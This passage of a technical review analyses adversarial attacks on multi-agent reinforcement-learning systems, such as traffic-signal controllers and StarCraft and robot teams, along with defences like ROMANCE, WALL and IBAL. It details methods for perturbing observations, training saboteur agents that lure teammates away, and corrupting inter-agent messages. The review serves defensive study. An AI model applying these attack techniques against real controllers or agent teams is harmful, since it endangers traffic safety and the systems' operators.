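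Random increases did much less damage, but this isn't good evidence that structure matters, because the random attacker may have made smaller changes. If its increases were spread evenly between zero and the limit, they averaged half the limit. With a limit of 20, that is ten vehicles per lane, and the resulting wait of 16.2 s is close to the 17.5 s that the fixed rule caused by adding ten every time. Saleh and colleagues attribute the weakness of random increases to spreading the budget instead of concentrating it. A random attacker with the same average change as the fixed rule would have tested this explanation directly.

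### A choice of aims and fewer attacked steps

Saleh and colleagues argue that a proxy still gives the attacker two advantages. One is a choice of objective. A *disruptive* attacker uses the proxy for an ordinary untargeted attack, which pushes the controller away from the decision it would otherwise make. A *selfish* attacker pushes it towards any decision that gives the attacker's own road a green light:

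$$J_{\text{selfish}} = \log \sum_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{own}}} \hat\pi(a\mid o+\delta).$$

Here π̂ is the proxy, o is the part of the observation it receives, δ is the change, and 𝒜_own is the set of decisions that serve the attacker's road.

The two objectives are defined differently, but the experiments don't show that they lead to different results. Saleh and colleagues give no separate figures for them. Every attack that did substantial damage, with or without a model, led to longer waits on the other roads but not on the attacker's. Under the partial-view proxy, vehicles on the attacker's road waited 1.7 s and those on the other roads 14.8 s, compared with 2.2 s and 3.2 s in normal operation. Under the fixed rule, the figures were 2.1 s and 18.3 s. When an attacker can only make one queue look longer, the same change will usually serve both objectives.

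The proxy's other advantage is that it attacked 77% of steps instead of all of them. This is probably because, when the controller is about to serve the attacker's road anyway, a longer queue there only reinforces that decision, so the best choice under the disruptive objective is to make no change. If so, the proxy skips steps where an attack has little effect. Showing that it chooses well which steps to attack would require comparing it with a fixed rule that attacks a random 77% of steps.

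A lower perturbation rate could make an attack harder to detect, but Saleh and colleagues did not run a detector. The damage is conspicuous because the average wait roughly triples. An operator looking only at the average might miss that nearly all of the delay falls on three of the four roads. Under attack, the controller gave the attacker's road a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%, and switched phases less often than usual. The delay therefore comes from the controller favouring one road for too long rather than switching erratically.

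### One controller or five

Saleh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many controllers they tested. They trained five with the same method but different random seeds, and attacked each through a partial-view proxy. At the ten-vehicle limit, the average wait rose from 5.4 s to 11.9 s, with individual controllers ranging from 10.0 to 13.3 s. Yet in their limitations section, they say all the results come from a single trained controller and leave repetition to a later version. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

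The five controllers make it more believable that the attack works in general, but they don't show what a copy adds, because Saleh and colleagues tried neither the fixed rule nor the real gradients on them. Nor did they try these in their tests with 20% more and 20% less traffic, where the proxy attack also remained effective. The comparison between a proxy and no model rests on one controller, which seems unusually fragile because its wait of 15.4 s under the proxy attack is above the range for the other five.

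That spread also weakens the paper's conclusion that the vulnerability lies in the reported traffic data and not in the policy. Controllers trained in the same way received false data under the same limits, yet some lost far more time than others. Testing a conventional controller without a learned policy on the same data would show how much of the damage is due to the policy.

Even under attack, the learned controller did better than a fixed timetable, which produced an average wait of 38.9 s on the same traffic, but a fixed timetable is easy to beat. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a learned controller at another simulated junction with a well-tuned signal that responds to detected vehicles, and found that the learned controller's delays were only 11% to 31% shorter. If the advantage in Cologne were similar, the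 average wait with such a signal would be at most about 8 s there, half that of the learned controller under attack.

### When the direction is not obvious

The fixed rule works because the attacker knows in advance whether to raise or lower each number. There are 65,536 combinations of directions for 16 numbers, and about 6 × 10⁸⁵ for the 285 numbers that each marine observes in the largest StarCraft battle in Andam and colleagues' tests. Few of the marine's numbers have an obvious harmful direction, since whether it hurts a marine to see an enemy as further to the left depends on everything else in the battle.

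Saleh and colleagues report one result for this harder case. When an attacker with the real gradients could change all 16 numbers in either direction, the average wait rose to 56.4 s, compared with 17.0 s when the attacker could only raise two of them. The added delay was more than four times as large. The experiment doesn't show how much of this extra damage an attacker could do with a proxy, because it included neither proxy. It also didn't include random noise, which might have caused much of the damage by itself.

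A no-model rule is also of little use to an attacker who wants a specific action. Always lengthening the queue on one road only pushes the controller towards serving that road. Chen and colleagues designed AdapAM to change its target action from step to step. A good copy should matter much more for such an attack, but their results don't confirm this because they include no transfer rates or noise control.

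An attacker does not always need a copy, however, even when there are many features and the attack can raise or lower each one. Andam and colleagues' Hadamard pattern also requires no model, and it did considerable damage in several team tasks.

### Networks of signals

In *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a simulated system of several junctions, each with its own agent. Their attacker can make only a limited number of attacks and saves them for critical states, which it identifies with a threshold that changes over time. They report that the attack significantly reduced the system's performance. This shows that a black-box attacker can harm a network of signals, but not whether a rule with no model would have harmed it as much.

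Saleh and colleagues tried a version of Ren and colleagues' timing rule at their single junction, where it acted on only 4% of steps and left the average wait unchanged. They attributed this to the threshold, which would need adjusting for each setting, so the failure is weak evidence about the original attack on a network.

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests a defence that reconstructs corrupted traffic data, and its results for undefended systems allow a comparison between attacks. Two of the attacks can query the controller's policy. The first looks for the change that moves the policy's output furthest from normal, and the second looks for the change that leads to the lowest estimated value. Uniform random noise with the same limit uses no knowledge of the policy. Five traffic datasets on networks of 12 and 16 junctions, two learned controllers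 and two noise levels give 20 comparisons for each attack. Average travel times were longer under random noise than under the first attack in all 20, and longer than under the second in 18.

Some of these differences are tiny, but others are large. In one 16-junction test, the average travel time was 971 s under random noise, 752 s under the attack on the policy's output and 507 s under the attack on its value estimates. The choice of controller made an even larger difference, since the average was 356 s with a rule-based controller on the same roads under the same noise.

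Li and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about noise from this, and the comparison has limits. Neither informed attack uses gradients, so both may have searched badly. The first also tries only to change the output, whether or not the change does harm. Untargeted attacks on StarCraft teams were less effective for the same reason. Neither attack trains a copy or learns which actions would cause the most delay, so the results don't show how a targeted proxy attack would compare with noise on a network of signals.

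## Misleading teammates through actions and messages

An attacker who controls one member of a team can mislead the others without falsifying anything they observe. If a controlled robot drives away from the meeting point, its teammates observe this correctly and may follow it. The controlled agent is the *saboteur*, and its teammates are the victims. A learned model of the teammates is still useful, but the attacker uses it to predict how they will react and doesn't need its gradients.

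### A saboteur that predicts its teammates

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed AMI, the attack used as a baseline in the AdapAM experiments. They suggest that an attacker could get a saboteur into a team by joining legitimately, as a car joins traffic, or by hijacking a member, such as one drone in a swarm. The attacker can't choose which agent to control or switch to another later. Once the attack begins, the saboteur acts only on its own observations.

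Training requires much more access, because the attacker plays many games with the team in a simulator, reads the global state and receives a reward when the team does badly. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can succeed with less access in a competitive game. Its attacker controls an opposing team and observes only part of the state, even in training.

An attacker could train the saboteur on the team's failures alone. AMI adds a second reward, for steering the teammates, and this requires a network that predicts what they will do next. Training maximises

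$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_\phi(a_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, \mathbf a_t),$$

where i runs over the teammates. This is behavioural cloning, except that the network turns the global state and everyone's current actions into each teammate's *next* action. The attacker can therefore ask what a teammate would do if the saboteur advanced, and what it would do if the saboteur stayed put. The training data suit this better than passive recordings would, because the saboteur keeps trying things and the data include the teammates' responses.

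### Why mutual information rewards the wrong behaviour

An obvious way to reward influence is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let b be the saboteur's action, y_i teammate i's next action, and c the current state together with the teammates' current actions. Then

$$I(b; y_i \mid c) = H(y_i \mid c) - H(y_i \mid c, b).$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose the saboteur goes left or right with equal probability and a teammate always follows it. The teammate's move has 1 bit of entropy if the saboteur's action is unknown and 0 if it is known, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible score. Now suppose the saboteur confuses the teammate, which becomes equally likely to go either way whatever the saboteur does. Knowing the saboteur's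 action no longer reduces the entropy, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0, and confusion scores lower than orderly teamwork.

Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the attacker being able to change only the saboteur's policy. Because the teammates' policies are fixed, the easiest way to raise the score is to fit the saboteur's actions to what the teammates do anyway. If the predictions were exact, a saboteur that merely copied its teammates without affecting them would score zero, because c already contains the state and the teammates' current actions. But ordinary coordination scores well, and errors in the predictor may also raise the score.

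AMI drops the second term, which removes the reward for being in step. What remains depends only on the teammate's average predicted behaviour over all the actions the saboteur might take:

$$\bar p_i(y) = \sum_b \pi^{\alpha}(b)\, p_\phi(y \mid c, b).$$

The saboteur can no longer gain by picking an action that happens to match a teammate's. Uncertainty alone is still a poor goal, though, since both cases in the example leave 1 bit of it. AMI therefore gives each teammate a target action ã_i and rewards the saboteur for making that action likely. In StarCraft, the saboteur's full reward is

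$$r^{\mathrm{AMI}} = r^{\alpha} - \lambda \sum_i \lVert \bar p_i - e_{\tilde a_i}\rVert_1 ,$$

where r^α is the reward for the team's failure, e is a list with a 1 for the target action and zeros elsewhere, and λ sets the weight of the influence term. The distance works out as 2(1 − p̄_i(ã_i)). If the target is "left" and the teammate follows a saboteur that goes left half the time, the distance is 1. It falls to 0 only if the saboteur consistently leads the teammate left.

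Li, Guo and colleagues tried five such measures in StarCraft and found that the choice made little difference. Three of them, the L1 distance, the L-infinity distance and the plain probability of the target, were almost bound to give similar results. With a single target action, they differ only by a scale factor and a constant, and the researchers tuned λ separately for each.

### Where the targets come from

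A second learner, trained with PPO, picks the targets. It receives the global state and every agent's actions, and gets the same reward r^α for the team's failure. It is meant to adapt to what the saboteur can achieve, setting drastic targets if the saboteur strongly influences its teammates and small but effective ones otherwise.

It is hard to see how this learner tells a good target from a bad one. As the paper describes the method, the saboteur's policy takes only its own observation as input, so the target the learner sets in a game does not affect the team's losses in that game. The target changes only the reward from which the saboteur learns afterwards.

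On one StarCraft map and one simulated running robot, AMI did better with its learned targets than when its goal was to make the teammates' actions as uncertain as possible. But this comparison doesn't show that *learning* the targets matters, because arbitrary targets would also push the teammates in a definite direction. Li, Guo and colleagues did not report a test with arbitrary targets.

### Results in simulation

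The main tests covered six StarCraft battles and six simulated robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents, all trained with MAPPO. They compared AMI with three attacks from two-player games, adapted to teams. AMI did best in 10 of the 12 tasks, over five training runs per attack. On the StarCraft map 3m, the other attacks all converged to the same result, and on one four-legged robot no attack worked. The tests measured the attacker's reward, which counts the team's own losses as well as the damage it does, so the results can't be converted into win rates.

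With λ = 0, AMI reduces to one of these rivals, the original adversarial-policy attack of Gleave and colleagues, which doesn't model the teammates. On the two tasks where Li, Guo and colleagues varied λ, adding the influence reward generally improved the attack. Adding mutual information instead often made the attack worse than using no influence reward, especially at higher weights, so a good predictor of the teammates evidently helps little when the reward is wrong.

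The advantage over λ = 0 is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of several values of λ for each task and the plain attack has no such setting to tune. Larger values of λ didn't always help. One reason they give is that weighting influence heavily also gives heavy weight to the predictor's mistakes.

### Ten robots in an arena

Li, Guo and colleagues also tested AMI on physical robots. Ten small e-puck2 robots start scattered around an indoor arena and have to gather in one place. One of them is the saboteur. The researchers trained the team and the saboteur in simulation, froze the networks and loaded them onto the robots. They ran every attack ten times, using the same ten sets of starting positions.

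AMI scored 5.43 points higher on average than the best rival attack, and its lead over each rival was statistically significant at the 5% level. The robots' paths are more informative than the score. Under AMI, a robot that had already joined the group sometimes left it and drove towards the saboteur. None of the rival attacks had this effect.

Ten trials are enough to show that the attack can still work when moved from simulation to physical robots. The starting positions varied between trials, but the trained saboteur was apparently the same, so the trials don't show how often training a new saboteur would produce one that can lure a robot away.

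### Misled teammates or a missing one

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that much of the damage from AMI could come from the team losing a cooperating member when one becomes a saboteur. They report that a single agent acting at random makes a team fail much more often, but they give no figures.

The objection applies more to the total damage than to the comparison between attacks, because every rival attack in the AMI tests also took one agent away from the team. AMI could still have beaten them by doing more direct harm, without misleading any teammates. In the gathering task, for example, a saboteur can keep the group incomplete just by staying away. The robot that left the group is the clearest evidence that teammates were misled, because losing an ally doesn't explain why another robot would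 turn round.

Peng and colleagues' attack avoids the problem because it leaves every team member in place. Their attacker controls neutral bystanders, which don't fight but move around in view of the team. The team's win rate fell from 95% to 8% on the StarCraft map 8m, and from 96% to 0% on MMM. The bystanders learn from an estimate of how much damage and delay the team suffers, without a network that predicts the team's actions. An attacker can therefore defeat a team without removing a member or copying its agents. But the bystanders may also just get in the way. Three of them presumably did so at a simulated road junction, where a single car's success rate fell from 72% to 28%.

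### Forecasting an opponent's next move

In AMI, the predictor is used only during training, to shape the saboteur's reward. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) also uses its predictor during the attack. It studies two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling. An imitator learns the opponent's policy with GAIL, the single-agent method behind AdapAM's proxies, and predicts the opponent's current move, which the attacker's policy takes as an extra input.

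They tested a plain imitator and one with an added goal. The second also learns to keep the attacker's reward low. This makes it a somewhat stronger player than the opponent it imitates, which is meant to help while data are scarce. The table gives the attacker's share of wins in 1,000 games. An earlier group's attack, which uses no imitator, has nearly the same objective.

| Game | Ordinary player | Attack without imitator | Plain imitator | Imitator with added goal |
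|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo, humanoid bodies | 7% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo, four-legged bodies | 39% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the attacker's wins in humanoid sumo and helped a little in Kick and Defend. Elsewhere it made no real difference or did harm. In four-legged sumo, all the trained attackers mostly drew because the opponent can easily force a draw.

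The attacker's policy could work out the forecast for itself, since the imitator computes it from the same state. The forecast must therefore help by making learning easier. To test whether the attacker relies on it, Bui and colleagues blanked out everything the attacker observes about its opponent. In humanoid sumo, the plain-imitator attacker still won 69% of games, while the attack without an imitator fell from 36% to 1%. This doesn't quite prove that the forecast is responsible, because an attacker that ignores its opponent altogether would also be unaffected. Blanking out the forecast too would have settled the question. In Kick and Defend, all five players have the same results to the percentage point with and without the blanking, so the blanking may not have worked in that game.

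### Imitation while the attacker keeps changing

Unlike a copy made from recordings of normal play, Bui and colleagues' imitator trains alongside the attacker and always gets fresh data from the situations the attacker creates. The difficulty is that these situations keep changing as the attacker improves. Their theorem limits the cost. If the imitator has trained against an attacker policy π^α and the final policy is π^α*, its shortfall on the imitation objective is at most

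$$2K \max_s \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\alpha}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^{\alpha*}(\cdot|s)\big)}, \qquad K=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\,\big(r_{\max}-\log(D_L-D_LD_U)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two attacker policies, r_max is the opponent's highest reward for a step, and D_L and D_U are the discriminator's lowest and highest outputs. As the attacker's policy converges, the divergence and the shortfall both go to zero.

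The bound is far too loose to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, discriminator outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, and no rewards, 2K is about 107,000, and a divergence of 0.0001 allows a shortfall of about 1,070. The discriminator's part of the objective can vary by only about 440 in total, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, even though a divergence that small can mean changing one action's probability by less than a percentage point. The theorem also concerns how well the imitator does against its discriminator, not how accurately it predicts the opponent's moves.

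### The saboteur's own network as a copy

A saboteur can mislead its teammates through the messages it sends them. Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker who has taken over an agent also has that agent's network. Their formulas use one set of parameters for the whole team. In such a team, that network is an exact copy of every teammate's policy, so the attacker doesn't need to record or imitate anything.

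In their victim-simulation attack, the saboteur works out what would mislead *itself* and sends that to the others:

1. The saboteur takes the messages it received at the previous step, because all agents send their messages at the same time and the current ones have not arrived yet.
2. It finds its own best action given those messages and its current observation.
3. For each message, it computes the direction of change that would make this action less likely.
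4. It averages these directions, changes each entry of its own outgoing message by ε accordingly, and sends the result to everyone.

(The printed formula has the sign of step 3 the wrong way round and would make the best action *more* likely, which is presumably a slip.)

The attack can fail even with a perfect copy of the network, because the saboteur feeds the copy its own observation instead of the teammate's. If the saboteur should go left and its teammate should go right, a message that discourages "left" may not harm the teammate. By contrast, AdapAM's attacker has the victim's true observation but an imperfect copy of the victim's network.

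Ma and Li tested the attack on two agents that have to reach a stationary prey on a 3×3 grid. With ε = 0.3, the win rate fell from 100% to 72.8%, compared with 98.0% under an earlier attack that has no access to any agent's network. This is a very small test. With one teammate there is only one message to consider, so the averaging in step 4 does nothing. They also didn't try random changes of the same size, so it isn't clear how much the network contributed.

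### Which messages to change, and when

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies the worst case, so it assumes a much stronger attacker, who knows all the policies' parameters and can intercept and alter messages on their way to one victim. Because this attacker already knows the policies, it needs no copy. At each step, it measures how strongly the victim's choice responds to each incoming message by summing the absolute values of the gradient for that message, then alters the messages with the highest totals. The attacker also uses these totals to decide which agent to attack and whether to attack at that step.

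They also compare the usual untargeted goal with two others. The "maximum" goal is to make the victim's worst action more likely. The "weighted" goal gives each action weight in proportion to how much worse it is than the best one. For the Stalker that rated its options at 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, the weighted goal puts about 98% of the weight on the third option, retreat, and almost none on the harmless second one.

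The choice of moment turned out to matter enormously in a simulated road network where up to 20 vehicles must avoid collisions. These vehicles share their observations and can only stop or go. The table shows attacks on about half of all steps:

| How the attacker picks victim and moment | Goal | Attacked actions that changed | Collisions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 0.14 | −28.2 |
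| Ratio of highest to lowest action value | Untargeted | 100% | 0.16 | −29.4 |
| Difference between highest and lowest value | Untargeted | 96% | 15.2 | −188.7 |
| Gradient totals | Untargeted | not given | not given | −31.7 |
| Gradient totals | Maximum | 99% | 18.0 | −218.4 |

The first attack changed the victim's action every single time and caused practically no collisions.

The difference between the last two rows is surprising because, with two actions, making the better one less likely is the same as making the worse one more likely, so both goals should produce the same perturbations. The likely reason is that the goal also affects when the attacker strikes. If the victim takes its preferred action with probability p, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p for the untargeted goal and to p for the maximum goal. The untargeted attacker therefore strikes when the two actions are almost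 equally likely and a mistake does little harm, while the attacker with the maximum goal strikes when the victim is very likely to take its preferred action, which is when the choice between stopping and going matters.

Choosing the messages made less difference. Ranking them by gradient did at least about as much damage as picking them at random in 29 of 30 scenarios, but in this road network the two did similar damage. In a navigation task with shared observations, several attacks at the lowest rate helped the team, raising the reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents' estimates of their actions were less accurate than the method assumes, so the action an agent rates worst is not always the most harmful.

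Teams that learned their own compact code with a method called RIAL were much harder to disrupt. In the same large road network, no attack caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode. These agents use a small fixed set of messages, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by at most 1. A receiver that rounded each message to the nearest valid one would therefore undo every change except those that left a message exactly halfway between valid ones. Standen and colleagues mention this kind of correction but did not test it.

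They did not test a black-box version either. If a team shares parameters, an attacker who has taken over one agent would already have the network needed to compute these gradients, as in Ma and Li's attack. To choose victims and timing the same way, the attacker would also need every agent's observation and incoming messages.

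## Training teams to withstand misled members

A designer can try to protect a team from a copying attacker in three ways. The first is to make the agents harder to copy, which was the purpose of randomising their actions. The second is to make each agent less sensitive to small changes in its observation, so that perturbations fail even if the copy is good. The third is to train the teammates to cope when one agent does something harmful.

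Most defences for teams aim to help the team cope with a misled member. A false observation can harm the team only by changing what the victim does. A team that could survive any behaviour by one member would therefore survive every attack on that member's observations, whether the attacker used a copy of the agent, its real parameters or no model at all. Nobody has trained such a team for StarCraft. Researchers instead train teams against particular attackers, and the results depend heavily on which attackers they choose.

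### An evolving set of attackers

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, the method used to train the "robust" teams in the AdapAM experiments. A limited number of times per episode, its attackers choose one agent and force it to take the action it rates lowest. They do not alter observations.

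A team that always trains against the same attacker may learn to beat only that one. ROMANCE therefore keeps a whole set of attackers and trains them to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\phi)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j)-\alpha L_{\text{div}}(\phi).$$

The first term falls as the n attackers do more harm to the team, and L_div grows as their behaviour becomes more varied. α sets the weight given to variety. Training alternates between improving the team against attackers drawn from the set and evolving the attackers against the improved team.

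In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested ROMANCE on six StarCraft maps. It worked well against new attackers of the kind it trains against, which they call EGA. Under these attacks, a ROMANCE team won 87.5% of its battles, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary QMIX team.

### Attacking the agents that help

Lee and colleagues designed their own attack to exploit the way such teams recover. When an attacker disrupts a single agent, its teammates can learn to protect or heal it. The Wolfpack attack disrupts those helpers as well:

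1. The attacker picks an agent at random and forces it to take the action that most lowers the team's joint value estimate.
2. For each teammate, the attacker works out how one training update in response to that loss would change the teammate's preferences among its actions.
3. For the next three steps, the attacker forces bad actions on the m teammates whose preferences would change most.

A transformer network predicts the states that would follow, so that the attacker can start when the attack would cost the team most.

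On 8m, where m is 3, a four-step attack forces up to ten actions, while an attacker limited to one agent could force four. Some of the extra damage must come from forcing more actions. But the choice of helpers also matters, because attacking the m agents closest to the initial victim did less damage.

The defence, WALL, trains a team under the Wolfpack attack. Lee and colleagues took a QMIX team with a million steps of ordinary training and trained it for three million more under attack, with the attacker always using the team's latest value estimates. Against new Wolfpack attacks, WALL teams won 93.4% of their battles on average, compared with 59.1% for ROMANCE teams and 39.4% for ordinary teams. WALL teams even did better than ROMANCE teams against EGA, winning 93.6%, and the training did not reduce their performance in normal battles. In one battle that Lee and colleagues illustrate,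 the agents that were not under attack moved to protect those that were.

Teams that had trained only against randomly chosen actions won 63.5% of their games under the Wolfpack attack, slightly more than the ROMANCE teams. ROMANCE's training against a varied, evolving set of attackers evidently did not prepare teams any better for an attack on several agents at once.

### Agents that cannot see one another

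Three of WALL's four designers were also behind the attack that defeated it a year later. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, describes both the attack and a defence called IBAL. Its training loop works like this:

1. At the start of each episode, split the team at random into two groups, with at most half the agents in the smaller one.
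2. In each agent's observation, set to zero the features that reveal most about what the other group is doing.
3. Let the agents choose their actions. With some probability, replace the smaller group's actions with those that have least to do with the other group's.
4. Update the QMIX team on the result, and raise the upper limit on that probability by 10% whenever the team's success rate reaches 80%.

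Steps 2 and 3 both use mutual information. It was a poor reward for AMI's saboteur because ordinary teamwork scores highly on it. An attacker who wants to destroy teamwork can instead minimize mutual information.

EGA and Wolfpack instead rely on the team's own value estimates, which can be badly wrong under QMIX for actions the team doesn't normally take. In the illustrated battles, EGA and Wolfpack often made units move back and forth, while the interaction-breaking attack made them retreat, which does more harm.

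The table gives win rates averaged over the six maps in the IBAL experiments. In the gradient attack, the attacker picks a random agent at each step and changes each feature of its observation by up to 0.1.

| What the team trained against | Gradient attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One ally missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary QMIX) | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
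| Random actions | 79% | 81% | 60% | 5% | 33% |
| Gradient attack | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| EGA (ROMANCE) | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

WALL looked robust against every attack in the 2025 tests, yet it won only 14% of battles under an attack that was not used in its training. IBAL generalises better. It did well against all four attacks and also when a unit was missing, which none of the attacks involves. But its designers chose the attacks, and IBAL might fail against a new one, as WALL did.

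The interaction-breaking attack is also much more severe than a small perturbation. On the three smallest maps, the settings imply that the attacker replaces one agent's actions at every step and also hides the two groups from each other. Yet on 3m, with three marines a side, the IBAL team won 78% of its battles under this attack. It won only 25% with one marine missing, so a team trained with misled members can evidently still make some use of them.

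The defence was less successful in the randomised battles of SMACv2. Under the interaction-breaking attack, IBAL teams won between 33% and 50% of battles, depending on the army, compared with 5% to 11% for ordinary teams. Their normal win rates were 52% to 78%.

### What these tests suggest about AdapAM

The IBAL experiments also include tests close to the controls that the AdapAM experiments lack. On 8m, an ordinary QMIX team won 93% of its battles without interference. It won 83% when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a random marine's observation at each step and also forced a random action on 30% of steps. It won 76% under the gradient attack. AdapAM perturbed one marine at a time by about the same amount on the same map, and the team it attacked won no battles.

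The two sets of experiments used different teams, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AdapAM's damage on 8m comes from more than adding noise to a fragile team. The attacker's choice of victims and target actions probably matters a lot.

The attacker may not need a good copy. With one marine missing from the start, the same ordinary team won only 13% of its battles on 8m. An attacker who could keep one marine out of the fight would therefore do most of the damage that AdapAM does, and a proxy might only need to be good enough for that. However, removing a marine isn't quite the same as misleading one, because a missing marine also can't absorb enemy fire.

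### Making observations harder to exploit

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) tries to stop false observations from changing the agents' actions in the first place. Four agents must reach their goals on an 8×8 grid with obstacles. They share one policy, trained with PPO, and each sees a 5×5 window around itself. If one agent turns the wrong way, it can block the others.

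The basic recipe, Adv-PPO, makes three changes to the training objective:

- About 30% of the training observations contain perturbations, which the method computes on a frozen copy of the original, unprotected policy. When Ahmed computed them on the policy in training instead, it soon stopped exploring.
- A penalty discourages the policy from changing its action probabilities under the worst perturbation within the budget:

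$$R_{\text{SA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_o\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_a \pi_{\bar\theta}(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o+\delta)}\Big].$$

- A similar, cheaper penalty does the same for random perturbations.

Here θ̄ is the current policy, held fixed as a reference while θ changes. The final policy is the version that does best under attack during validation, even if another version does better on clean observations.

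A stronger recipe adds *randomised smoothing*. Imagine adding random noise to an observation many times and recording which action the policy prefers each time. A smoothed policy takes the most frequent one. If that action wins with probability of at least p, no change to the observation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed policy's choice. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.13. The recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, adds a small training penalty when this radius is too short.

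Ahmed tested 21 attack settings, including some that used the policy's own gradients and others that simulated faulty sensors. The agents' success rate is the share of them that reach their goals.

| Policy | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

The smoothing theorem doesn't guarantee these measured gains, because it applies to a policy that averages over noise at every decision, and the agents don't use that policy. When Ahmed tried it, success without any attack fell to about 65%. The certified radius is also much smaller than the attacks. It averages 0.14, while a change of 0.2 to all 75 numbers in an observation has a norm of 1.73, about twelve times as large. A guarantee that each agent keeps its action under small changes wouldn't cover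 larger ones.

Ahmed also tried smoothing the hardened policy by training a new policy on its behaviour. The certified radius rose to 0.21, but the success rate without an attack dropped to 57.5%. The new policy drifted into situations that its training data did not cover, as a cloned policy does.

The worst-case improvement from 2.5% to 77.5% is hard to interpret. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a single gradient step with a budget of 0.2. Yet in a separate test with the same budget, ten steps and five random starts, the ordinary policy still achieved 72.5%, compared with 82.5% for the best hardened one. A search with more steps should normally do at least as much damage, so either the 2.5% came from a different attack, or the longer search found changes that altered actions without doing much harm. With a budget of 0.3, the gap was larger, at 42.5% against 75.8%. The hardening clearly helps,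 but less than the improvement from 2.5% to 77.5% suggests.

Rounding each input would be a much simpler defence against the gradient attacks. Every number in a true observation is 0 or 1, so rounding would remove any change smaller than 0.5. It would not help with sensor faults that turn a 0 into a 1. Ahmed deliberately leaves the inputs alone to test the training method.

### Who has attacked these teams through copies?

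Only ROMANCE has been tested against an attacker that uses proxies, in the AdapAM experiments, and it gave almost no protection there. The attackers in the WALL tests read the team's real value estimates. The interaction-breaking attacker trains a network to predict some agents' actions from other agents' actions, much as AMI does, but uses it to measure how the agents depend on one another, not to compute perturbations. Ahmed's perturbations come from the original policy during training and from the hardened policy's own gradients in testing, not from a copy trained on recordings of the hardened agents.

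An attack through a copy could still find weaknesses that Ahmed's tests miss. Those tests use real gradients, which should usually serve an attacker at least as well as a copy, but training can make a network's gradients uninformative without removing its weaknesses. A gradient search on the real network then gets stuck, while a copy with smoother responses can still guide the attacker. Testing this would require little more than a set of recordings and a cloned policy.

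The more important gap in the tests of WALL and IBAL is that their attackers choose the victims' actions by fixed rules, whereas AdapAM learns from the team's losses which actions do the most harm. The tests force actions on the victims directly, which is more reliable than any perturbation. But a proxy attacker who chooses better actions could do more damage, even if many of the perturbations fail.

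Such tests can never establish that a team is secure. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, prove a version of this for teams in which some unknown members secretly replace their assigned actions. Suppose a team can follow plan A or plan B, and a hidden saboteur could wreck one of them but has not yet done so. Both plans have worked equally well, so the team's records look the same whichever plan is vulnerable, and no method of learning from those records can reliably avoid the vulnerable plan.

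Sun and Wang express this as an exact sum over K episodes:

$$\text{Reg}^{\text{sec}}_K=\text{Reg}_K+D_K.$$

The left side measures how far the team's worst-case results fall short of the best worst case that any policy could achieve. Reg_K makes the same comparison using the team's expected results under the attacks that took place. D_K is the additional harm the attacker could have done. The team can learn to keep Reg_K low, but it can't observe D_K. Similarly, good results against EGA or Wolfpack don't show how much more harm a better attacker could do.

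### Teams of language models

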